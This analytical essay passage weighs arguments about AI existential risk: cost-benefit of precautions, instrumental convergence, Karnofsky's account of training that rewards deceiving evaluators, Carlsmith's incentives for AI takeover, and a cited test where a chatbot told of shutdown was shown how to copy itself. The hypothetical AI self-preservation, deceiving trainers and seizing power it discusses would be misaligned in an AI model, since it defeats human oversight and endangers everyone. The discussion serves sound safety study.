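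The time frame matters too. *AI Survival Stories* covers the next few thousand years. A steady risk of 0.01% a year adds up to a 26% chance of destruction over 3,000 years, but only 0.5% over 50. A person might therefore accept the paper's 5% without being alarmed about the lifetimes of people alive today. The paper says its challenges could also apply to shorter periods, but its case against oversight depends heavily on the long time frame.

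A commenter on Astral Codex Ten calls the debate "null hypothesis football", because one side assumes that the risk is zero until somebody proves otherwise, while the other assumes danger until somebody proves safety. Neither assumption is evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* finds hardly any scholarly work that rigorously and systematically develops a case against existential risk from AI. But scholars seldom write papers against ideas they find far-fetched, so the lack of such work is poor evidence that the sceptics are wrong.

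Whether an AI is likely to attack is a separate question from whether developers should be allowed to build it. Drug companies have to show that a new medicine is safe before they can sell it. The rule makes sense because the companies profit from the medicine and are in the best position to test it. It doesn't imply that most untested medicines are poisonous. Similarly, it may be reasonable to require AI developers to answer "Why wouldn't it be dangerous?" before they build a system that could defeat humanity. If they have no good answer, that may be a reason to stop them, but it doesn't show that the system would attack.

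The burden of proof also depends on what the sceptic claims. A sceptic who puts the chance of destruction at 0.01% has to explain why humanity is so safe, and the four stories are a useful checklist for doing so. Sceptics don't have to explain this if they claim only that the danger is unproven, but then they can't treat the risk as zero when deciding what to do.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

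Decisions don't have to wait for the burden of proof. Suppose a precaution costs *c*, and let *L* be the loss if the catastrophe happens. If the precaution lowers the probability of the catastrophe by *p*, it is worth taking when

*p* × *L* > *c*

The ability claim supports a very large *L*, since defeat would affect everyone. It also removes one reason for thinking that *p* must be zero, that AI could never succeed, but it doesn't otherwise show how large *p* is.

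Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, makes a related complaint using a formula from risk analysis, in which risk is hazard times exposure times vulnerability. The exposure could be every human life from some point in the next decade until the sun burns out, but he thinks people who call the hazard "AI" have hardly specified it.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the roughly $10 million at which American policymakers value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If the risk is spread over two decades, avoiding it could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic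 to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

Dividing a precaution's cost per person by $10 million gives the reduction in each person's risk of death that it must exceed to be worth taking. A $10 precaution must reduce that risk by more than one in a million, and a $1,000 precaution by more than one in 10,000. A large *L* therefore makes cheap precautions easy to justify, but expensive ones still need a substantial *p*.

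*p* is easy to confuse with the total chance of doom, estimates of which vary enormously. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, while Vermeer says forecasters often predict a 0 to 10% chance of extinction by 2100. Neither figure measures how much a given precaution would help. A law that cut a 2% risk to 1% could be worth a great deal, whereas a law that left a 50% risk unchanged would be worthless. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, suggesting that the probability of doom given a particular safety strategy may be more relevant to decisions.

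The rule can also go wrong if *L* grows without limit. Karnofsky wants to focus on risks that "could matter for billions of years". If the loss includes 10 quadrillion future lives, then removing one chance in 10 billion is worth a million lives in expectation, and almost any sacrifice seems justified. The same reasoning would justify almost any sacrifice to prevent some other imaginable catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that democratic governments cannot base policy on this reasoning, because it implies that people now alive should accept extreme sacrifices. They also argue that governments don't need it, since standard cost-benefit analysis already implies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Jones reaches a similar result for AI risk. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce it can be justified without placing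 any value on future generations.

### Giving up AI's benefits

The most drastic precaution would be to stop building advanced AI, which would mean giving up its benefits. Vermeer rejects this option in Scientific American, arguing that it makes sense only if people don't care much about those benefits. Because they do care, he thinks they shouldn't give up the benefits to avoid "a potential but highly uncertain catastrophe", even if that catastrophe is human extinction.

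He is right that the mere possibility of a catastrophe isn't enough reason to stop. But if the danger is probable enough, even people who care a great deal about the benefits have reason to stop. A catastrophe can be uncertain and still likely, so his conclusion needs a judgement about *p* that the RAND study doesn't provide.

*The Economics of p(doom)* models a benevolent planner who weighs the great wealth AI might produce against the risk of extinction. If the risk came only once, at the moment of AI takeover, the planner would accept AI only if that risk was below 0.28%. If the risk instead kept growing as people became richer, the planner would never accept AI. If nobody could stop AI, the planner would still give up at least 10% of consumption each year to avoid the danger, even using the low estimates of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who doubts the risk.

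In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, all of whom will eventually die without some great advance in medicine. In a simplified version of his models, these people can expect another 40 years of life without superintelligence and 400 with it, if it goes well. Launching it would then raise their life expectancy at any risk of immediate death below 90%.

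The surgery comparison leaves out consent, because a patient chooses the operation, whereas a few companies or governments would choose superintelligence for everybody. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström writes that at 58 he is one of the existing people Bostrom has in mind, but that he finds the case for speeding up "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

The thresholds of 0.28% and 90% differ by a factor of more than three hundred. They are based on different assumptions about what AI would bring and whose interests count, so proving that AI could defeat humanity would do little to reduce the difference.

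Stopping AI might also leave other dangers in place. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, records several speakers who expect superintelligent AI to help humanity survive nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change. If they are right, *p* should be the net change in the chance of catastrophe from all causes. That change could be negative, in which case stopping AI would make extinction more likely.

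Legal scholars disagree about what to do when nobody can estimate *p*. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes John McGinnis, who sees "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risks now, because regulation would hold back extraordinary benefits. It also cites Cass Sunstein, who criticizes strict precaution but thinks a large margin of safety makes sense when a potential catastrophe has no known probability, and that regulators should choose the cheapest way to achieve it. Sunstein's view is a good argument for starting with measures that cost little or have other uses, such as the safety research Vermeer recommends.

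The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, objects that focusing on existential threats takes attention away from things that matter now. Her objection is a reason to keep alarm in proportion, though a small number of people can study a danger without everyone else having to think about it.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers recalls that his main argument used to be that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. He remains very unsure how worried to be, but he has joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical research on AI safety because the stakes are so high. He points out that if mathematicians can lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they will save more than eight million lives in expectation.

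Even a far smaller effect would justify the cost. If a life is valued at $10 million, a $100 million institute would only have to reduce the chance of everyone dying by about one in 800 million. But nobody could measure an effect that small, or even be sure that the institute had reduced the risk.

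## Why ability says little about likelihood, and the replies

How much a precaution is worth depends partly on how likely defeat is without it. That likelihood has three parts:

P(defeat) = P(able) × P(attempt | able) × P(success | attempt, able)

The vertical bar means "given that". The first factor is the chance that AI systems strong enough to defeat humanity will exist in the period under discussion. The second is the chance that such systems will try, and the third is the chance that an attempt will succeed. Karnofsky's forecast bears on the first factor and the ability claim on the third, but neither gives a value for the second.

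Suppose a reader finds Karnofsky persuasive on both points and puts the first and third factors at 0.9 each.

| Chance of an attempt | Chance of defeat |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0008, or about 1 in 1,200 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.81 |

On these figures, the chance of defeat is at most 81% (the last row), and it may be far lower. More evidence of AI's strength would change little, because raising both factors from 0.9 to 1 makes each result only about a quarter larger, while moving from the first row to the third makes the result 500 times larger.

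Facts about an AI's ability can show that the danger is small, but not that it is large. If an attempt to defeat humanity had only a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance of defeat could be no higher than 1%, whatever the AI's aims.

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that Yudkowsky told the journalist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. For the formula's three factors to multiply to 0.995, each must be at least 0.995. Kraus considers such confidence premature, but also thinks it's too early for sceptics to declare victory.

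### Powerful agents that hold back

One way to estimate the middle factor is to check how often other agents that could do enormous harm actually do it. Nine states have nuclear weapons and have held them for a combined total of roughly 500 years. Only one has used them in war, in August 1945.

That is encouraging, but less informative than it looks. If each state had a 0.6% chance of using a weapon in any given year, 500 country-years without use would occur only about 5% of the time, so the true rate is probably lower. But a rate of 0.1% would produce such a run 61% of the time, and a rate of 0.001% almost always. The record therefore gives little basis for distinguishing a small risk from one a hundred times smaller. The years also aren't independent, since the states were watching each other.

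A defender of the ability-first argument can also reply that these states held back for reasons that might not apply to an AI. Their leaders live among people whom a nuclear war would kill. They depend on workers, farmers and trading partners, and they expect retaliation. An AI might not need food or a habitable climate, and it might not need workers once machines could maintain its hardware.

Nuclear powers also lack the ability in question. They could destroy much of the world, but none could attack everyone else and gain from it. Their record shows how agents behave when an attempt would be ruinous, but the formula is about how they behave when it would probably succeed. The nearest exception is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had the bomb. It did not try to conquer the world, but it had few bombs and its leaders answered to voters who had just been through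 a war.

The neuroscientist Tony Zador made the case for deterrence in a 2019 exchange among AI researchers, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He argued that if a robot is not all-powerful, killing people is risky because they will retaliate. They might also build protector robots at least as well armed as the attacker. If the robot is all-powerful, he said, it has endless other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied that an AI nobody could ever switch off is one of the things people are trying to avoid.

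Zador's first point concerns the third factor in the formula, because retaliation deters only if it might work. His second point is relevant to motive, since an AI strong enough to exterminate people could also protect itself by gentler means. But the force field would still leave humans without control, so it is a much stronger argument against extinction than against disempowerment.

### Would the same argument condemn corporations?

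Grace, in her counterarguments for AI Impacts, tests the standard case for AI risk by replacing "AI system" with "corporation". The result runs roughly as follows:

1. Corporations pursue goals, because doing so pays.
2. Their goals differ from humanity's. A company that cared only about revenue might do well for a while, then gather enough influence to harm society openly.
3. Corporations can do far more than any individual, so a set of them with bad goals could take control of the future.

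Grace thinks this identifies real problems with corporations, but people don't generally consider those problems existential threats. Defenders of the AI argument can reply that corporations are different because the humans in them can rein them in, or because they aren't smart or coherent enough. She answers that the argument then has to include these differences, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations.

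If corporations aren't smart enough to defeat humanity, the ability claim doesn't apply to them, and their good behaviour is little evidence of how agents that could defeat humanity would behave. A more interesting difference is that corporations have human staff, who can refuse an order, leak a document or resign. A company whose workers were all copies of one AI would lose that restraint.

As for coherence, Grace doubts that companies will want single-minded AI. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. She imagines AI systems "behaving like someone who is trying to make Walmart profitable". They would forecast demand and plan strategy but wouldn't look for ways to control everything that could affect Walmart's profits. Most of their goals might also concern the next few years, which would give them little reason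 to take over the world.

In his exchange with Russell, LeCun drew a more hopeful lesson from corporations. He argued that societies have used laws for millennia to align powerful organizations with the common good, and he expected AI to be easier to govern because people can change its objectives directly. He conceded that laws occasionally fail to do this with corporations and governments.

One of the worst failures was the East India Company, a shareholder-owned trading company that conquered much of India with its own army. It operated where no court or rival could stop it. The example supports Grace's demand for more detail, because it suggests that corporate restraint depends heavily on the surrounding institutions. It also partly supports her opponents, who expect a sufficiently strong AI to escape those institutions. Grace herself notes that incentives keep most ill-intentioned people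 from doing anything too objectionable, but probably work less well on more capable agents.

She concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

### Intelligence without a wish to dominate

Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, argues that fears of AI conquest confuse intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, but it doesn't supply the goal. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he writes. In humans, reasoning comes with a desire to beat rivals and amass resources because natural selection is competitive, but a machine that reasons need not have that desire.

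LeCun and Zador made the same case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They wrote that intelligence doesn't generate a drive for domination "any more than horns do". Orangutans are clever and largely solitary, and the females don't seek dominance. Among Asian elephants, the females cooperate in close groups while the males fight over mates, so dominance seems to follow testosterone more closely than intelligence. LeCun still expects people to stay in charge. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation about the future of science, he compares AI systems to research assistants who may be better scientists than their supervisor, and says "we will still be their boss".

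This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a clever enough machine will crave power, but a weaker answer to instrumental convergence, which doesn't assume such a craving. Russell illustrated this with a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person.

Suppose the robot gets 1 point for delivering the coffee, and the person has a probability *q* of stopping it. Leaving the person alone earns the robot 1 − *q* points on average, while pressing the button earns it 1, so it does better by pressing the button whenever *q* is above zero. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation" and pointed out that it involves no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

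LeCun replied that nobody sensible would build such a robot, just as nobody would build a car without brakes. In the same arithmetic, if the robot loses *c* points for harming a person, pressing the button is worth 1 − *c*, so the robot leaves the person alone as long as *c* is greater than *q*. Since *q* can't exceed 1, a penalty of 2 points is always enough. He added that the robot's reason to protect itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee.

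In the toy example, Russell is right that a dangerous attempt doesn't require a wish to dominate, and LeCun is right that one extra term in the objective can prevent it. They disagree about whether developers of far more complicated systems will get all the necessary terms right. Richard Mallah, another participant, thought there were too many caveats to list and strong commercial pressure to release AI before it was safe. LeCun cited Facebook, his employer at the time, which had stopped maximizing clicks after problems appeared. Russell took this as proof of his own point, since the company had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system.

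Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton for work on deep learning, suggested that the two sides might tolerate different levels of risk. Perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, and Russell was not. If every failure to solve it led to an attempt by AI to defeat humanity, the 0.1% chance of failure would be the figure in the first row of the table above.

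The argument has continued in much the same form. *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)* (Boudry, 2026) contrasts real systems with the film computer that kills its crew to avoid being switched off. Hinton sides with Russell, telling Quanta Magazine (*Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI*, 2026) that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals would come to see a need to survive.

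Hinton had been describing a test in which researchers told a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs, because nothing else mattered. They then gave it a company email saying that it would be shut down and explaining how it might copy itself to a new server. He concluded, "They want to survive like we do." The test is better evidence for his argument about subgoals than for that conclusion. The researchers supplied both an overriding goal and a means of escape, so an escape would show that a model can treat its own survival as a step towards an assigned goal, but not how often models have such goals when nobody assigns them.

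### From useful power to catastrophic power

Instrumental convergence is the main candidate for filling the gap between ability and attempt. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that its defenders slide between claims of very different strength. He separates three:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
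- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would pursue them to a degree that, if successful, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad, a philosopher, has many goals that money would serve, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. So the first claim doesn't establish the second. The second doesn't establish the third either, since plenty of people want a salary and very few want permanent control of the world. A prediction of takeover depends on the third claim, so it needs a reason to think AI systems would care so little about the consequences.

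Some researchers have tried to supply that reason with mathematics. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 model by Alexander Turner and colleagues, in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much it values later rewards. The model defines the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

*V* is the most reward the agent could collect starting from *s*, and *R* is the reward for already being in *s*. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction at the front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. A powerful state is therefore one from which an agent could do well at many different goals.

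Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options tend to have more power, and that keeping options open tends to be the best policy. In a simplified case, an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room where it can settle in any of nine places. Of all the ways to assign ten different rewards to these ten outcomes, nine in ten put the highest reward in the room. A patient agent heads for the highest reward, so in this sense most goals favour avoiding shutdown.

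Thorstad accepts the theorems but raises three objections to using them as evidence of a coming takeover. First, avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents would go on to accumulate resources at others' expense, but they offer little argument for it. An agent could equally want power, in their sense, to save the whales. Thorstad also cites the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, because it would leave fewer other agents to interact with.

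Next, Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 91 states and the room still has nine, the highest reward is in Dreamland in 91 shuffles out of 100. Taken at face value, the theorem now implies that most agents would choose Dreamland, so developers could make AI safe by offering it to them. A reader could reasonably object that a clever agent would see little difference between Dreamland and being switched off. Thorstad sympathizes with this objection, but it implies that counting states is a poor way to predict what an agent will do.

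Thorstad's last and deepest objection is that a claim about most shuffles of an agent's values is little evidence of the values it actually has. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping how much he values those two options would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options creates many more shuffles in which he is a criminal, but doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, developers train AI systems, imperfectly, on a great deal of material about what people value, rather than giving them goals at random.

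These objections show that the theorems don't supply the missing premise. The theorems would still be worrying if training left AI systems with something close to random goals, but they don't establish whether it does.

Thorstad also considers the less formal argument that AI systems will be misaligned and will therefore seek power. A system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. To threaten humanity, a system would have to care far too little about disempowering people, or care so much about something else that it outweighed all other concerns. He grants that training goes wrong in smaller ways. In one experiment, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys started collecting keys and ignoring the chests. But the agent was very simple, and he thinks such errors become rarer as systems learn from broader data.

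As an illustration, he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. The answer shows that a language model can interpret a badly worded goal sensibly, which is an improvement on the literal-minded machines of older thought experiments. But it is weak evidence about what a powerful system would do, because a system with dangerous aims would have good reason to give the same answer.

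Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments do not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. That is a reason not to put the chance of an attempt at 0.5 because of those arguments, but putting it at 0.001 would need separate evidence.

### Karnofsky's separate case for motive

In his follow-up essay on Cold Takes, Karnofsky tries to show, without relying on the theorems, how ordinary training could produce a dangerous aim. By writing it, he concedes the critics' main point, that the claim about ability doesn't support a forecast without a separate argument about motive.

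Karnofsky's argument starts with a person who trains an AI by judging its answers and rewarding those that seem good. The judge will eventually be wrong about something. The AI could learn to answer honestly, or it could learn to give whatever answer the judge will think correct. If the judge is mistaken on 5 questions out of 100, answering honestly earns 95 rewards and matching the judge's beliefs earns all 100. Training therefore favours the rule that includes deceiving the judge. A panel of auditors would help, but the AI would then learn to satisfy the panel. Karnofsky mentions an early experiment in which a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

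He then argues that the resulting aims would probably be unintended and ambitious. Evolution selected humans for having children, but they came to pursue status and pleasure and invented birth control. He admits that this analogy has many problems, including that developers have tools evolution lacked. He also suggests that developers might select for ambition by accident. An AI whose only aim was to double its computing power would stop being useful once it had done so, and its owners would replace it. After many such replacements, the systems still in use would tend to have aims that are harder to satisfy.

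The last step in Karnofsky's argument is that control of the world would help with almost any ambitious aim. Winning a chess championship fairly and sitting in a chair for five minutes are exceptions, but he doubts that people will train powerful AI to have aims like those. He finds this step "reasonably convincing, but less so than the rest", and thinks more detailed discussions of it tend to be inconclusive. Any argument that an unintended aim would lead to an actual takeover depends on this step.

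Karnofsky also answers Thorstad's bank robbery example. He agrees that some people wouldn't take over the world even if they could, because it wouldn't feel right, but he suspects that this scruple would be very hard to train into AI reliably. Trainers can punish only the grabs for power that they notice and can stop. An AI might learn from this not to seize power, or it might learn to wait until nobody can stop it. In either case, it would behave the same way in every test that the trainers control.

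This is a real reason to doubt that human restraint will carry over. But it shows only that the two lessons are hard to tell apart in training, not that AI will usually learn the dangerous one. Thorstad would answer that a system with a broad grasp of human morality is more likely to learn the intended lesson, and Karnofsky's essay doesn't rule that out.

Karnofsky thinks that disaster is more likely than not, but he is assuming that developers take no specific countermeasures. To get an overall chance of an attempt, a reader has to allow for the possibility that developers do take precautions:

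P(attempt | able) = P(careless) × P(attempt | able, careless) + P(careful) × P(attempt | able, careful)

Suppose, for illustration, that an attempt has a 60% chance if developers are careless and a 5% chance if they are careful, and that there is an 80% chance they will be careful. The overall chance is then 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 16%, so someone could accept Karnofsky's conclusion about the careless case and still think an attempt unlikely. Other readers will think the chance that developers are careful is much lower than 80%, given how hard the companies are competing.

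### A thousand systems

Defenders of the ability-first argument have another reply, which works even if each AI is very unlikely to attack. There will be many AI systems, and it may take only one. If *n* independent systems each have a probability *p* of making an attempt, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 0.001, the total climbs quickly:

| Number of independent systems | Chance of at least one attempt |
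|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% |

If each of a thousand AI systems has an independent 0.1% chance of trying to defeat humanity, there is a 90% chance that all of them are able to, and each attempt then has a 90% chance of success, the chance of defeat is about 53%. For a single system it is 0.08%. A sceptic who relies on AI systems normally behaving well therefore has to show that exceptions are extremely rare.

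Some systems may also be less safe than others. Bengio asked how anyone could guarantee that no single person would act stupidly or greedily and release a dangerous AI. If 999 systems each had a 0.01% chance of making an attempt and one careless developer's system had a 30% chance, the chance of at least one attempt would be 37%, mostly because of that developer's system.

The calculation depends on the systems being independent, which isn't true of copies of one model. If all thousand systems share the same training and would all make the same choice, the chance of an attempt stays at 0.1%. If they come from ten independently trained models, with a hundred copies of each, the chance is about 1%. It would be closer to 0.1% if the companies training the models used similar methods.

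Karnofsky's own view is that similarly trained AIs may well share many goals. This weakens the reply, because training a thousand systems may create far fewer than a thousand separate chances of failure. But if training did go wrong, all of them might turn at once. Shared training concentrates the danger in a single rare disaster, although on average one system in a thousand turns whether they fail separately or together.

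The calculation also assumes that one system is enough to defeat humanity. In Karnofsky's scenario, systems of roughly human ability can win only in great numbers. If an attack needed at least ten of the thousand systems to turn against humanity, and each did so independently with a probability of 0.001, the chance would be about one in nine million. Kraus makes the related point that in a world with billions of AI agents, alignment might not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. For a large coalition to form, the systems' motives have to be linked, by shared training or by some agreement between them, and the 63% then no longer applies.

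So the reply works only if the systems have independent motives and each could defeat humanity on its own. These conditions are hard to meet together because the other 999 systems would mostly help defend people. If humans alone are about as strong as one system, as in the earlier example of ten populations, a lone attacker would have a thousandth of the defenders' strength. It could still win if it were far ahead of the others, as Bostrom's superintelligence would be, or if it released an engineered pathogen.

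## How little motive would be enough

An AI may be more likely to try to defeat humanity the more easily it could succeed. In his 2021 report, Carlsmith observed that few people devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, because the return on so much effort is too low, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. An AI that could take over the world with almost no effort or risk might likewise need only a weak reason to do it. If so, evidence that an AI has overwhelming ability is also some evidence that an attempt is more likely.

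### Carlsmith's comparison

Carlsmith develops this idea in a 2025 essay about when AI would have an incentive to "go rogue", meaning to seek power in harmful, unintended ways. He thinks his earlier work left instrumental convergence too vague. An AI may have some incentive to seek power and still have stronger reasons not to.

Such incentives matter only for an AI that can make plans, act on them and stick to them, and that considers rogue plans. The AI must also care about outcomes in the world over a period long enough to gain power and then use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task has little use for a plan that takes a month. Carlsmith expects developers to build agents that roughly meet these conditions, because customers will want help with goals such as growing a company over five years. He sees no strong commercial case for AIs that care about the unlimited future.

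An AI of this kind compares its best rogue option with its best alternative. Five things affect the result:

- **Satisfaction:** how good the best alternative is, by the AI's own standards.
- **Ambition:** how much it values the pay-out, which is the power it would hold after succeeding.
- **Inhibition:** how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the path to power.
- **Chance of success.**
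- **Aversion to failure:** how bad it would be to try and fail.

Carlsmith's example is an employee deciding whether to steal from her company by hacking its payment system. She might want the money but decide against it because she likes her job, thinks stealing is wrong, or expects to get caught.

A simplified formula for the comparison says that going rogue is the better choice when

*p*(*A* − *I*) + (1 − *p*)*F* > *N*

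where *p* is the chance of success, *A* the value of the pay-out, *I* the cost of violating inhibitions along the way, *F* the value of the situation after a failed attempt, and *N* the value of the best alternative.

### When takeover is easy

Most of this formula drops out if the AI is overwhelmingly capable. If success is almost certain, the AI can ignore what would happen if it failed. If it has many routes to power, it can probably find one that its inhibitions don't rule out. For example, an AI with a firm rule against lying might find a way to mislead people that doesn't match its internal definition of a lie. The formula then reduces to *A* > *N*, so the AI only has to prefer ruling the world, however slightly, to its best alternative.

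In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), an earlier version of the essay, Carlsmith suggests that the classic arguments of Bostrom and Yudkowsky seem to need only a weak claim about motive because they assume that AI would be extremely capable.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) supports part of this with decision theory. Suppose ten outcomes are possible, and an agent can choose between two kinds of influence. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that would be happy with nine of the ten outcomes prefers the first option, because it can rule out the tenth. An agent that wants only one of the ten prefers the second, which gives it a 25% chance of getting that outcome instead of 11%. Neither option gives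 more power overall, so predicting the choice requires knowing something about the agent's goals.

But both agents would want absolute power, because it would let each of them bring about the outcome it likes best. Tarsney shows that power close to absolute is nearly as attractive, unless the agent would have to give up a great deal to get it or its prospects are already very good. In a world like today's, where even the most powerful people cannot hope for absolute power and pursuing power is risky, knowing that power is generally useful may not help much in predicting what an agent will do.

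These results don't account for the possibility that an agent dislikes seizing power in itself. Tarsney argues that someone who knows nothing about an agent's values should consider such a dislike no more likely than an equally strong liking. But Thorstad's objection applies here too, since developers don't give AI systems values at random.

### An illustration with numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an AI values its best lawful option at 100 and the aftermath of a failed takeover at 0. The last column shows how much the AI would have to value ruling the world for a takeover attempt to make sense.

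| Type of takeover | Chance of success | Cost of violating inhibitions | Value needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99.9% | 0 | More than 100.1 |
| Risky | 50% | 20 | More than 220 |
| Long shot | 10% | 20 | More than 1,020 |

In the easy case, the AI will attempt a takeover if it thinks ruling the world would be just 0.2% better than its lawful option, but in the risky case it has to think ruling would be more than twice as good.

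The result also depends heavily on how much the AI values the lawful option. If that option is worth only 1 to the AI, the value needed falls to 22 in the risky case and 30 for the long shot. An AI that values ruling the world at 100 would then gamble on a 10% chance. One reader of the 2024 essay expects roughly this situation, guessing that a misaligned AI's values would overlap so little with people's that the harmless alternatives would be worth almost nothing to it.

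Carlsmith uses an example of Bostrom's to show how much the argument depends on takeover having almost no downside. An AI has the task of making at least one paperclip, and it takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. If it was already 99.9% sure, world domination could improve its chances by at most 0.1 percentage points. If the attempt carried even a 1% risk that people would shut the AI down and destroy the paperclip, the expected loss would be about ten times the largest possible gain.

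Even if takeover were very easy, an AI might not want it. Carlsmith imagines someone who would accept a peaceful kingdom as a gift, but who could conquer the real one only by reducing it to a nuclear wasteland. He also imagines a person who wants to make one paperclip and spend the next week with family. A month-long conquest would make the paperclip slightly more secure, but the person would miss the week with family. A defender of the argument can answer both examples by supposing that the AI is powerful enough to take the kingdom undamaged and still enjoy the other things it wants. But this requires a stronger claim about the AI's abilities, which is harder to establish.

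### When takeover is hard

Carlsmith thinks the inference from "power would be useful" to "the AI will seize it" is much weaker when takeover is difficult. In the discussion of *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, he writes that for AIs in this position he doesn't know of "a very clean argument for expecting problematic power-seeking". He sees mostly a list of difficulties, which become more worrying as takeover gets easier. He also agrees with critics that how his 2021 report treated instrumental convergence was one of its weakest parts.

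The harder a takeover would be, the more ways people have to prevent it. They can reduce its chance of success through better security, or train AIs to be inhibited about using the few methods that might work. If an AI could win only by hacking data centres and lying to people, fairly crude training against hacking and lying might be enough. Neither security nor training has to work perfectly by itself. Societies combine similar measures against crime, by making it difficult and teaching children that it's wrong.

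*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) takes seriously the argument that instrumental convergence would lead to takeover, but notes a further objection. A capable AI might find a more effective way to reach its goal than first acquiring general-purpose power. A person who wants to solve a chess problem, for example, doesn't usually start by getting rich.

The argument from slight ambition therefore fits Bostrom's superintelligence better than Karnofsky's population of human-level AIs. Karnofsky's AIs could win only by acting together, perhaps after years of secret preparation, and they would have to divide what they won. If ten AI populations with different goals each got a tenth of the world, and each valued that share at a tenth of the whole, then each would have to value the whole world at more than 2,200 in the risky case above. Less ambition would be enough if the AIs shared one goal, so that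 none lost anything by sharing power, or if cooperation made victory nearly certain.

### Barnett's objection: the lawful route

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett, commenting on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, argues that AIs would usually do better by gaining power lawfully. An AI could seek the right to own its labour, sell its services, and buy a "gargantuan number of paperclips" with the proceeds. Like Bales, he points out that war is costly even for the winner, and he adds that other AIs with selfish goals would have reason to resist. Barnett also thinks a future war would more likely be fought between mixed coalitions of AIs and humans than between AIs on one side and humans on the other.

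He also objects that if powerful agents with different values always had reason to overthrow one another, as the opposing argument implies, history would contain far more attempts to take over the world. He gives himself as an example, since most people don't share his values and they haven't violently disempowered him.

Like the restraint of the nuclear powers, this is weak evidence about an AI that could expect to win easily.

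A commenter replied that Barnett was really denying that takeover would be easy. Barnett answered that something can be easy and still not be worth doing. If an AI could lawfully get 99% of what it would have as ruler of the world, and a takeover would destroy 2% of it, then attacking would leave the AI worse off even if it were certain to win. He also argued that the advantage of attacking over compromising may shrink as takeover becomes easier.

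Barnett is right that an AI wouldn't necessarily take over just because it could do so easily. But if a takeover required almost no effort or risk, an AI would have reason to prefer it unless it could get almost everything it wanted lawfully. An AI with modest goals could do that by earning a salary, but one that wanted as many resources as possible would have to lawfully acquire nearly everything, which might leave people with little influence.

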